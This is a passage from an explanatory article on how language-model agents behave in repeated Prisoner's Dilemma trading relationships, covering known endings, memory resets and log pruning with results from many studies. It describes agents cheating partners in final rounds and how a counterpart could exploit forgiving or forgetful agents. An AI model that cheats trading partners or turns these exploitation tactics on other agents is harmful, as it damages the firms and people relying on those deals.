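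Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. Affonso writes that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see its agent defect 33 times as often. But by his own figures, defections would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent of moves, which is slightly less than double.

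The comparison between large and small models is also uneven. The 16 mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times per pairing. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds that it could respond to, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 50 per cent. Haiku's own response rates suggest that it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of those rounds, instead of 37, if its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did. So a good part of the gap between the two models may come from how their partners played, although a model's own moves also affect how its partners behave.

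The rates at which a model cooperates after cooperation and after defection are more useful to a partner. The last two columns below show the average points a partner would earn per deal in the running example, estimated from these rates. The estimates are rough because they assume each model responds only to the last move and behaves the same way in all ten games.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner that always cooperates | Partner that always defects |
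|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 18% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 5% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11% | 3% | 0.32 | 1.11 |

A retailer's agent that maximized its principal's payoff would pay the manufacturer in full if the manufacturer's agent ran on GPT-4o Mini, but cheat if it ran on GPT-5 Mini. If the manufacturer upgraded to GPT-5 Mini and kept the same instructions, the retailer's agent could therefore start cheating.

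The models differed most in the tenth round, which the prompt had identified as the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. These rates come from few games, because each frontier model played each opponent only once. According to the theory, an agent should defect in a true last round. But if the manufacturer describes a session of five deals as though it were the whole relationship, an agent that plays like Gemini 3 Pro will probably cheat in the fifth deal, and the next instance of the agent will face the retailer's response.

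## Short horizons and known endings

The firms in a short relationship may not know when it will end, or they may both know which deal will be the last.

Suppose the retailer has a one-in-ten chance of dropping its supplier after each order. The two firms can then expect ten deals in all, the same number as under a contract for exactly ten, but the incentives differ. With a random end, an agent in its tenth deal still expects nine more, as it did in its first, so δ stays at 0.9. Under the contract, the number of remaining deals falls every month, and an agent that cheats in the tenth has no future deals to lose.

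When the agents don't know which deal will be their last, they can sustain cooperation even at the 0.5 threshold, where the firms expect only two deals. But if a contract fixes the number of deals at a hundred and both agents reason as the standard theory assumes, they will not cooperate on any of them.

A fixed end has this effect only if the players know about it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models kept cooperating in about nine rounds out of ten until the end of a 15-round game. The models had not been told the length, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium, although an earlier version of the paper had counted it as a departure from the theory. But a known maximum is enough to undermine cooperation. If both agents know that their dealings can't continue past the thirtieth month, they can reason back from that month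 even if the dealings may stop sooner.

### Backward induction over ten deals

The tenth deal is the same as a one-off deal, so both agents defect and each principal gets 1.

In the ninth deal, both agents can foresee that they will defect in the tenth whatever they do now. They therefore treat the ninth as a single deal and defect in it too. The same argument applies to the eighth deal, and so on back to the first, so each principal earns 10 points over the contract instead of 30. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the same proof for a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help someone else. At every step, the donor's current choice doesn't affect its later payoffs.

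The argument requires stronger assumptions about the agents the further back it goes. An agent needs no view about its partner to defect in the tenth and final deal. To defect in the ninth, it must expect its partner to defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth. To defect in the first, it must expect its partner to follow the whole chain of reasoning and to expect the agent to follow it too.

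An agent without that confidence has to decide when to stop cooperating. Suppose the buyer's agent plays grim trigger but plans to cheat in the tenth deal anyway. The supplier earns 30 points if its agent first cheats in the ninth deal, 28 if it first cheats in the eighth or tenth, and only 14 if it cheats from the start. Each agent would like to stop one deal before the other, but stopping much earlier loses many points.

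### Three ways out

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other side can sustain cooperation through most of a long game. Suppose the supplier's agent thinks the buyer's agent is either a program that plays tit-for-tat to the end or an agent that always cheats. The supplier's agent could deliver full quality for nine deals and cheat on the tenth, or start cheating earlier if the buyer's agent cheats first. This plan earns 32 points against the tit-for-tat program and 9 against the agent that always cheats. Cheating from the start earns 14 and 10 respectively. The cooperative plan therefore gains 18 points or loses 1, so it does at least as well on average if the chance of facing the tit-for-tat program is at least 1 in 19.

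A calculating buyer's agent can use this doubt. If it invents a deduction early, it reveals that it isn't the program, and the supplier's agent will defect for the rest of the contract. It does better to imitate the program until near the end. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. A longer contract therefore adds cooperative deals without raising that limit.

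Abraham Neyman (1985) considered players too simple to count to the end. They are automata, programs with a fixed number of internal states that change state according to what the other side does. To cooperate nine times with a cooperative partner and then defect, an automaton needs ten states. With fewer, it would have to return to an earlier state before the tenth deal, and it would then repeat the same loop without ever defecting. An automaton with nine states therefore has to start defecting by the ninth deal or not at all. Against grim trigger, defecting in the ninth deal earns 5 + 1 over the last two deals, the same 6 points as cooperating, so it gains nothing. Cooperation in all ten deals is then an equilibrium. This doesn't fit a language model whose prompt gives the round number, but it could fit an agent whose records don't show how many deals are left.

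Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna (1985) studied games in which a single round has several equilibria. In the example it has only one, so in the last deal the agents can't threaten each other with anything worse than what they already expect. Suppose each agent could also refuse to trade, leaving both firms with nothing. If one refuses, the other can't do better than refuse too, so mutual refusal is a second equilibrium.

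The agents could then plan to cooperate in the first eight deals and defect in the last two, and to refuse all remaining deals if either cheats during the first eight. Cheating in the eighth deal gains an agent 2 points but loses it the 2 points that mutual defection would have brought in the last two deals. Neither agent gains by cheating, and each firm earns 26 points instead of 10. Benoît and Krishna proved that threats of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes in a long enough game, much as the folk theorem shows for endless games.

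### How people behave near a known end

Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). Their subjects played many games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder. Both the length and the payoffs affected how much people cooperated at first, though neither would matter if people used backward induction. Much of the difference came from how confident a person had to be in the partner before cooperating was worthwhile. In the running example, an agent with a four-deal contract must believe there is at least a 1 in 7 chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat, compared with 1 in 19 for ten deals.

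With experience, people came to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and then defect. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as people played more games. Backward induction predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift was slow, and Embrey and his colleagues used simulations to study why. People learn from the partners they meet, and while most partners still cooperate until late in the game, a player has little reason to defect much earlier.

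### Five models and the chance of stopping

Pal and colleagues tested whether five language models released in 2024 or 2025 respond to these differences: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one experiment they told the models the chance that the game would end after each round. They used the same payoffs as in their neutral test and again ran 50 trials for each decision.

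| Chance of stopping | δ | Gemini opens with cooperation | GPT-5 cooperates after cheating a cooperator | Claude, GPT-4o and Llama each open with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 49 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 37 or 45 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 or 30 | 39 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 or 23 | 9 | 50 |

Some rows list two figures for Gemini because two tables in the paper give different values, but both tables show a clear fall. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation but became less willing to cooperate after a defection. Claude gave identical answers at every stopping probability, and Llama's hardly changed. GPT-4o's replies to mutual defection varied with no consistent trend.

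None of these values of δ is below the cooperation threshold, so a model that always opens with cooperation is consistent with the theory. At δ = 0.5, though, it should open this way only if it is certain that its partner will cooperate too. By contrast, the older GPT-4 in the experiments by Akata and colleagues defected in every round once it was told of any stopping probability, however small.

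For a sharper test, Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs. They set T at 10 + x, R at 10, P at x and S at 0, and raised x from 0 to 10. The cooperation threshold is then x/10, so each increase in x makes cooperation harder to sustain. Gemini opened with cooperation in 46 of 50 trials when x was 1, in 40 when x was 5 and in only 5 when x was 9. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation in 48 trials when x was 9, but it cooperated after mutual defection in only 24, down from 49 when x was 1. Claude's behavior didn't change between x = 1 and x = 9.

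When x is 10, mutual cooperation earns no more points than mutual defection, so even a patient agent has no reason to cooperate. GPT-5 opened with cooperation in 8 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14, and Claude, GPT-4o and Llama in all 50. This is a mistake for an agent that is supposed to collect points. GPT-5 and Gemini may have adapted more than the others because GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort and Gemini also reasons before answering.

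### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues then had the models play each other, and themselves, for ten rounds. When the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all of its games, while the other four models never defected.

Those four models missed the easiest step of backward induction, defecting in the last round, which requires no assumption about the partner. The incentives are the same in a one-round game, where Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42. Only Llama always cooperated there too. So Claude and GPT-4o seem to have cooperated in the tenth round because they treated it as part of a repeated game, without working out that nothing came after it.

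GPT-5 timed its defection as well as possible against the other four models, earning 32 points in each game while its partner earned 27. Against its own copy it earned 28, and could have earned 30 by defecting one round earlier. However, each pairing played only one game, with settings chosen to make the models' answers nearly repeatable, so the result doesn't show how often these models would behave differently.

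A known ending also had little effect in a larger group game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. People usually contribute about half at first and less as the rounds go by. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, at every model size. The models cooperated more when the prompt described the game as indefinite rather than finite, but they didn't contribute less in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo attributes this to the models recognising the type of game rather than calculating from the round they are in.

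### One sentence in the prompt

When Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt, the models that had not responded to a fiftyfold increase in the chance of stopping could change their behavior completely. The table shows in how many of 50 trials each model cooperated in the first round.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Even chance of stopping | "Maximize your own number of points" | "Try to get more points than the other agent" |
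|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 10 or 23 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The sentence about beating the other agent does change the goal. An agent that wants to finish ahead gains nothing from a deal that gives both sides 3. Four of the five models switched to defecting always or nearly always, while Llama played grim trigger. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected always or nearly always.

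The instruction to maximise one's own points is more troubling, because the neutral prompt already gave total points as the reward. An agent can often earn more over several rounds by cooperating, yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o moved to defection or close to it when given this instruction. A manufacturer might well write a similar instruction for its agent without meaning to end a profitable relationship.

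Friendly wording carries a different risk. When the prompt asked the models to accumulate many points without exploiting the other side, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in every trial, even right after the partner had cheated them, so a partner could take 5 points from them in every deal. Most managers would see little difference between that prompt and one that asked the models to maximise their points and keep the other's welfare in mind, but under the second prompt Claude always retaliated after being cheated, while GPT-4o did so only about half the time.

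### Below the threshold

Pal and colleagues never tested a δ below 0.5. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested lower values with the same payoffs in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran tournaments between language models and ten standard programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of every player, and over five phases the players that scored well gained copies at the expense of those that scored badly. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models the chance that the match would end after each round and told them to maximise their total score.

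| Chance of ending | δ | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved as the threshold implies. Its cooperation fell modestly while cooperating could still be the better choice, and it defected almost every time once it couldn't. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose instead. At a δ of 0.25, honest dealing is worth 4 points against a partner playing grim trigger and cheating is worth 5.33, so GPT-4o mini gave up points even against partners that would have punished cheating. It had disappeared from the tournament by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16.

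The models also wrote a short reason for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a sample of these reasons. At the 75 per cent setting, the classifiers agreed that Gemini had considered the length of the game in 146 of 148 cases, and that GPT-4o mini had done so in 3 of 10. In one answer, GPT-4o mini cited the 75 per cent chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case it continued.

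Each tournament ran only once, and the rates depend partly on which opponents survived. The collapse in Gemini's cooperation is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the small differences between 10 and 25 per cent could easily come from the mix of opponents.

### Random and fixed endings compared

Separating the effect of an uncertain end from the effect of a short game requires keeping the expected length the same. Dal Bó (2005) did this with people, and Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated the experiment with six language models. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which puts the cooperation threshold at a δ of about 0.54. The games with random endings had a δ of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the fixed games lasted one, two or four rounds to match their expected lengths. The table shows the share of moves that were cooperative.

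| Expected rounds | People, random end | People, fixed end | Models, random end | Models, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

People cooperated more when the end was random, and more still when δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75. On average, the models also cooperated more when the end was random, but raising δ hardly changed how often they cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found their models insensitive to δ. The oddest result is in the first row, where the game continues with probability zero and is therefore a single deal. People treated it as one, but the models cooperated twice as often as they did when the prompt announced one round.

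The difference between these averages comes mainly from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in almost every game with a random end and in about a third of the moves in games with a fixed end, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Without these two, the average for four expected rounds is lower with a random end (about 14 per cent) than with a fixed one (about 18 per cent). OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both built to reason at length, almost always defected. Constant defection is an equilibrium at a δ of 0.75, but so is cooperation, which would have earned them nearly twice as much.

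Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) also used both kinds of ending in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, with a known length of 50 rounds in one setting and a 5 per cent chance of stopping in the other, but they don't compare the two.

The best evidence on later models comes from Affonso's ten-round games, whose prompts stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, never cooperated in the last round, a pattern Affonso compares with the reputation-building that Kreps and his colleagues described. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 and 59 per cent of last rounds, far above the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives as typical for people.

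The two Claude Opus models had started at 99 to 100 per cent. Their opponents included programs that always defect, and retaliation alone would bring the rate down, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models noticed the end. Newer models haven't converged on one way of handling a known end. Google's have moved from cooperating in the last round to defecting in it, while Anthropic's larger models mostly still cooperate.

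### What a partner can gain from an agent that ignores the end

Suppose the manufacturer's agent never looks ahead to the end of a ten-deal contract but retaliates whenever the retailer's agent cheats. The retailer's agent does best to cheat only in the tenth deal, so the manufacturer earns 27 points instead of 30. If both agents used backward induction all the way to the first deal, they would earn 10 each. In a contract like this, a principal therefore loses much less when its agent fails to reason about the end than when both agents reason it through.

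Cheating on the last order does more harm if that order is unusually large. If it is ten times the normal size, the victim loses 30 points, as much as ten ordinary deals were worth. Very short relationships are also dangerous, because an agent that opens with cooperation loses a point to each partner that always defects and earns too little from its other partners to make up for it.

How an agent responds to being cheated matters more than whether it foresees the end. In Pal and colleagues' neutral test, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after being cheated but returned to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. A partner that always cheats such an agent alternates between 5 points and 1 point. At δ = 0.9, this is worth about 31 points, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating throughout, while Claude's principal gets fewer than 5. Claude's strategy still won most of the tournaments that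 Pal and colleagues ran between the five models' strategies, because none of the others fully exploited it.

Claude was harder to exploit when the prompt showed it the last two rounds instead of one. With two rounds visible, it withheld cooperation for two rounds after being cheated, so a partner who always cheated would earn 5, 1 and 1 points in a repeating cycle. At δ = 0.9, the discounted total is only about 25 points.

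The firms can also avoid a fixed end. Suppose there is some chance after every tenth deal that they sign another ten-deal contract on the same terms, and both agents play grim trigger across contracts. An agent that cheats in the tenth deal gains 2 points but loses 20 if the contract is renewed, and more if it is renewed again. Ignoring interest, a renewal chance of one in eleven is enough to make cheating unprofitable. The manufacturer would have to include that chance in its agent's instructions.

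## What memory resets do

An agent can lose its record of earlier deals while the two firms go on trading. An update might wipe its files, or a new instance might start without its predecessor's notes. The firms have as much future trade ahead of them as before, but an agent can't retaliate for a bad shipment it has no record of.

### Random resets

The following illustrative calculation uses deliberately simple assumptions. Both agents play grim trigger. After each deal, both lose their records simultaneously with probability ρ, then start again by cooperating. Neither agent can cause or foresee a reset.

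Let V be the value of cooperating from now on, and W the value once mutual defection has begun. Resets don't interrupt cooperation, so V is R/(1 − δ). They do end punishments:

W = P + δ[(1 − ρ)W + ρV]

An agent that cheats gets T now. It then faces W if the records survive and V if they don't, so restraint pays if:

V ≥ T + δ[(1 − ρ)W + ρV]

Since V = R + δV, this is the same as δ(1 − ρ)(V − W) ≥ T − R. Subtracting the equation for W from the one for V gives V − W = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − ρ)). Putting the two together:

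δ(1 − ρ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A chance of a reset after each deal weakens deterrence exactly as much as an equal chance that the firms stop dealing with each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.95, grim trigger can sustain cooperation with resets after up to about 47 per cent of deals. At that limit, the average record lasts only about two deals. Tit-for-tat, with its threshold of 2/3, tolerates resets after about 30 per cent of deals. With payoffs of 5.5, 3, 2.5 and 0 and the same δ, even grim trigger tolerates resets after only 12 per cent.

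Resets can also help when an agent sometimes mistakes honest play for cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9 and this happens in 5 per cent of deals. Without resets, grim trigger earns each firm an average of 2.38 points. If both records are erased after a fifth of deals, the average rises to 2.77, because resets end the mistaken punishments. Cheating still isn't worthwhile, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 is about 0.68. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) uses a shared random signal to let players leave a punishment together, and a joint reset works in a similar way.

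If the records vanish after every deal, ρ is 1 and no δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. The agents face each deal as if it were the only one, however long their principals keep trading. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that players who remember nothing can only use strategies that ignore what the other side did.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, tested this on 368 students, with payoffs that also put the cooperation threshold at 0.5. The students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a random partner each round. Before each choice, they saw what they and that partner had done in up to four of their previous meetings, depending on the condition. Cooperation started at about 50 per cent. It fell to about 10 per cent among students who saw no history, and eventually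 rose above 50 per cent in every other condition. The students who saw no history also couldn't recognise their partners, so the missing record may not be the only reason their cooperation fell.

### Resets at a known time

Suppose the firms clear both records every Friday, after the fifth deal of the week. The fifth deal then can't affect the following week, so both agents defect in it. By backward induction, they also defect in the other four. The firms would earn 1 point per deal, even though they expect to trade for years.

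If each deal carries a one-in-five chance of a memory reset, records also last five deals on average, but cooperation is still possible at a δ of 0.95 because the effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. A firm that has to delete records regularly, perhaps for privacy reasons, therefore has reason to carry a short summary over to the next week.

### When only one side forgets

Deterrence depends on the injured side's record. Suppose the supplier's agent cheats and then loses its own record. The buyer's agent still has the evidence and stops paying in full. With no record of having cheated, the supplier's agent delivers full quality for one round, earns nothing, and then defects too. Its principal gets 5, 0, 1, 1 and so on, instead of 5, 1, 1, 1. Erasing the offender's memory therefore doesn't cancel the punishment, and in this case the supplier loses an extra point.

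It is different if the buyer's agent is the one that forgets. Let ρ be the chance that it loses its record after each deal, and suppose the supplier's agent remembers everything. A supplier's agent that always cheats gets T in the first deal. In later deals it gets T whenever the buyer's agent has just forgotten, and P otherwise. Restraint pays if:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[ρT + (1 − ρ)P]/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to the same condition as before, δ(1 − ρ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), except that ρ is now the chance that the other side loses its record. At a δ of 0.95, a retailer whose agent forgets after half of its deals can't deter the manufacturer from cheating, however good the manufacturer's own records are. Against a supplier that always cheats, the retailer would average half a point per deal, less than it would get if both sides always defected.

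Separate resets can also prolong a quarrel that a joint reset would end. If only the supplier's agent forgets, it delivers full quality, sees deductions from its payment and starts to retaliate. When the buyer's agent later forgets, it pays in full, receives a bad shipment and resumes retaliating. Under grim trigger, the quarrel ends only when both agents forget after the same deal. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of forgetting after each deal, that takes 25 deals on average, compared with five if they always reset together.

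A longer record is of limited use against a partner with a shorter memory. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) relies on a proof of this by William Press and Freeman Dyson. For any strategy the longer-memory player uses, there is another that uses only the history both players remember and gives the other player the same average score. If the retailer's agent reacts only to the last deal, the manufacturer's agent could therefore hold it to the same score with a record of only that deal.

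### A log in place of the agent's memory

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) had to insert the relevant history into the prompt as text at every step. An agent's memory of a partner is therefore usually a log, which the principal can keep. If the manufacturer gives every new instance the same log, ρ is the chance that the log goes missing or the instance fails to read it, regardless of how often instances stop.

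In theory, a log of one deal is enough for an agent that cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the last deal. Its cooperation threshold is still 0.5, because each month of mutual defection leads both agents to defect again the next month.

Some policies depend on facts from older deals. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defines a bounded-memory strategy as one that responds identically to any two histories with the same last κ rounds. An agent that sees only the last ten deals can't distinguish a supplier that forged an inspection certificate two years ago from one that never did. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) contrasts this finite recall with finite memory, in which a player keeps one of a limited number of internal states. A state can carry information about an event however long ago it happened, so a one-line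 note about the forged certificate could be more useful to the agent than a hundred recent invoices.

The outcomes in the folk theorem can still be possible when players have limited memory. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium* (2021) cites work by Hamid Sabourian and others that extends the theorem to players who recall a fixed number of periods. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) proves a version for two players whose payoffs are reduced for using memory, in the limit as that reduction approaches zero.

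### The Memory Curse experiments

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much history helps language models. Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a sum and the one that names less gets a bonus. The researchers told the models there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and asked them to maximise their long-run total and to reason before each choice. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times, for up to 500 rounds each time.

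The grim-trigger formula gives a minimum δ of about 0.63 or less for each of the four games, so patient players could cooperate in all of them. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in some of the settings.

| Game and model | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral-7B | 82 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 94 | 85 |
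| Prisoner's Dilemma, other five models | 3 to 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 90 | 83 | 71 | 65 | 46 |
| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 15 | 7 |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 99 | 98 |

Without history, the models had no past moves to reciprocate, and they cooperated less than 15 per cent of the time in the public goods and trust games, except for Mistral in the public goods game. Letting the models see a single past round raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to at least 99 per cent for every model, which fits the theory well.

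Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral's in the trust game, from 38 to 35 per cent. Others were large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1 per cent with two visible rounds to 20.6 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90 per cent or more whenever at least two rounds were visible. The Prisoner's Dilemma was still the least affected game, with five of the seven models cooperating almost perfectly at every history length above zero.

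According to Liu and colleagues, the decline happens because a stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the prompt for a long time when 80 rounds are visible. As the history grew, the models' written reasoning used fewer words about cooperation and mutual benefit. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, such words were 57 per cent less frequent with 80 rounds visible than with two. The models' reasoning didn't become much more suspicious.

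The researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, to separate the effect of the history's content from the effect of its length. The table shows cooperation rates in the trust game as percentages.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 88 | 45 |
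| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 84 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 45 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 36 | 29 |

Prompt length alone can't explain the collapse, since cooperation rose in all five models while the length stayed the same. The invented records also raised cooperation more than a two-round window did, so the models were responding to the false evidence of a good partner as well as to the absence of old defections. In the Traveler's Dilemma, mixing defections into the invented records cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 42 to 3 per cent, while both Llama models stayed at 100.

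The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, and from between 17 and 85 per cent to at least 96 per cent in the other three. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But about 98 per cent of the examples that passed their filter for such reasoning ended in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned just to cooperate. It also played against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would still punish a cheat.

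In a further test, the models gave only their choice, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game under this condition, compared with 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned. This was the largest difference between the two conditions, and reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. Gemma contributed to the public pool 53 per cent of the time with reasoning but never without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time without reasoning, even when they had no history to reciprocate. At least some of this cooperation was therefore probably default behaviour, which a partner could exploit.

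### A new model with the old log

If the manufacturer replaces the model behind its agent but keeps the log, the new model has the same facts but may not follow the same strategy. In the trust game with 78 invented rounds, the models were given nearly the same history, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 36 to 97 per cent. Two models from the same developer can differ as much. With 80 rounds visible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B mostly defected.

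A manufacturer that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore end a good relationship even if it keeps every record. It can reduce this risk by storing its policy alongside the facts. The policy might be to answer a false deduction with two months of reduced quality and then return to full quality. The manufacturer would still have to check that the new model follows it.

### Why more history can hurt

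In theory, an agent loses nothing by having a longer log, because it can ignore the older entries, but the models in these experiments often didn't. The theory also usually assumes a clean record, whereas a real log contains mistakes, and a long one keeps them visible to the agent.

Ma and colleagues found that longer memory both helped and hurt cooperation in people. Students who saw a longer record of unbroken cooperation were less likely to defect, but those who saw more than one round of unbroken defection were less likely to try cooperating again. Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, when students saw two past rounds, and significantly lower when they saw four. The experiment showed them at most four rounds, so it provides little evidence about a log of 80.

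Hishiki and colleagues found that even shorter histories reduced cooperation. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a map, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours and could move away from them. As the visible history with each neighbour grew from zero to three rounds, cooperation fell from 90 to 8 per cent among agents with assigned personalities, and from 96 to 51 per cent among agents without them. Agents with no history could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which may be why they did so much better than the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The program also reversed 3 per cent of moves at random, so the logs contained defections that no agent had chosen.

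More memory doesn't always reduce cooperation. In the evolutionary model in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, perfect memory consistently led to more cooperation. But players in that model use memory of their own payoffs, not of a partner's past moves, to decide which strategy to adopt. The language-model results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models released between 2023 and 2025, so newer agents may handle long logs better.

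### Deleting old offences

A retailer could delete old offences from its agent's log so that they don't prolong a quarrel. But a supplier could then cheat and wait for the deletion. The retailer therefore has to keep an offence in the log until the punishment has cost the supplier more than it gained by cheating.

Suppose δ is 0.95, and after an offence both agents defect until the retailer deletes the log entry recording it, then cooperate again. Each deal of punishment loses the supplier 2 points. Cheating on an ordinary order gains 2 points, so the entry must last for two deals to deter it. Cheating on an order ten times the usual size gains 20 points, so the entry must last for 15 deals. A log that shows only the last five deals would therefore deter cheating on the ordinary order but not on the large one. The retailer must also delete the entries for defections made as punishment, or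 they could set off more punishment.

Which entries a reset erases matters as much as how old they are. *Optimism brings accurate perception in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) measures trust in a partner as (c + 1)/(c + d + 2), where c and d count the partner's past cooperations and defections. A supplier with 60 good shipments and 20 bad ones would score 0.74. Erasing the bad ones would raise its score to 0.98, erasing the good ones would lower it to 0.05, and erasing the whole record would set it to 0.5. In the paper, agents can remember only a limited number of partners, and they forget either cooperators, defectors or randomly chosen partners. When an agent forgets a defector, its trust in that partner returns to 0.5.

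A firm that prunes its agent's log can be at a disadvantage if its partner doesn't do the same. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw two past rounds of the trust game with agents that saw 80, and in all five models they tested, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds and its partner in 4 per cent. If the retailer's and supplier's agents cooperated at those rates, independently of each other, the firm with the short log would average about 0.8 points per deal and the other about 2.2. The retailer could limit this loss by keeping the full archive and restoring old entries to its agent's log if the supplier cheats again.

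## New partners, new identities and reputation

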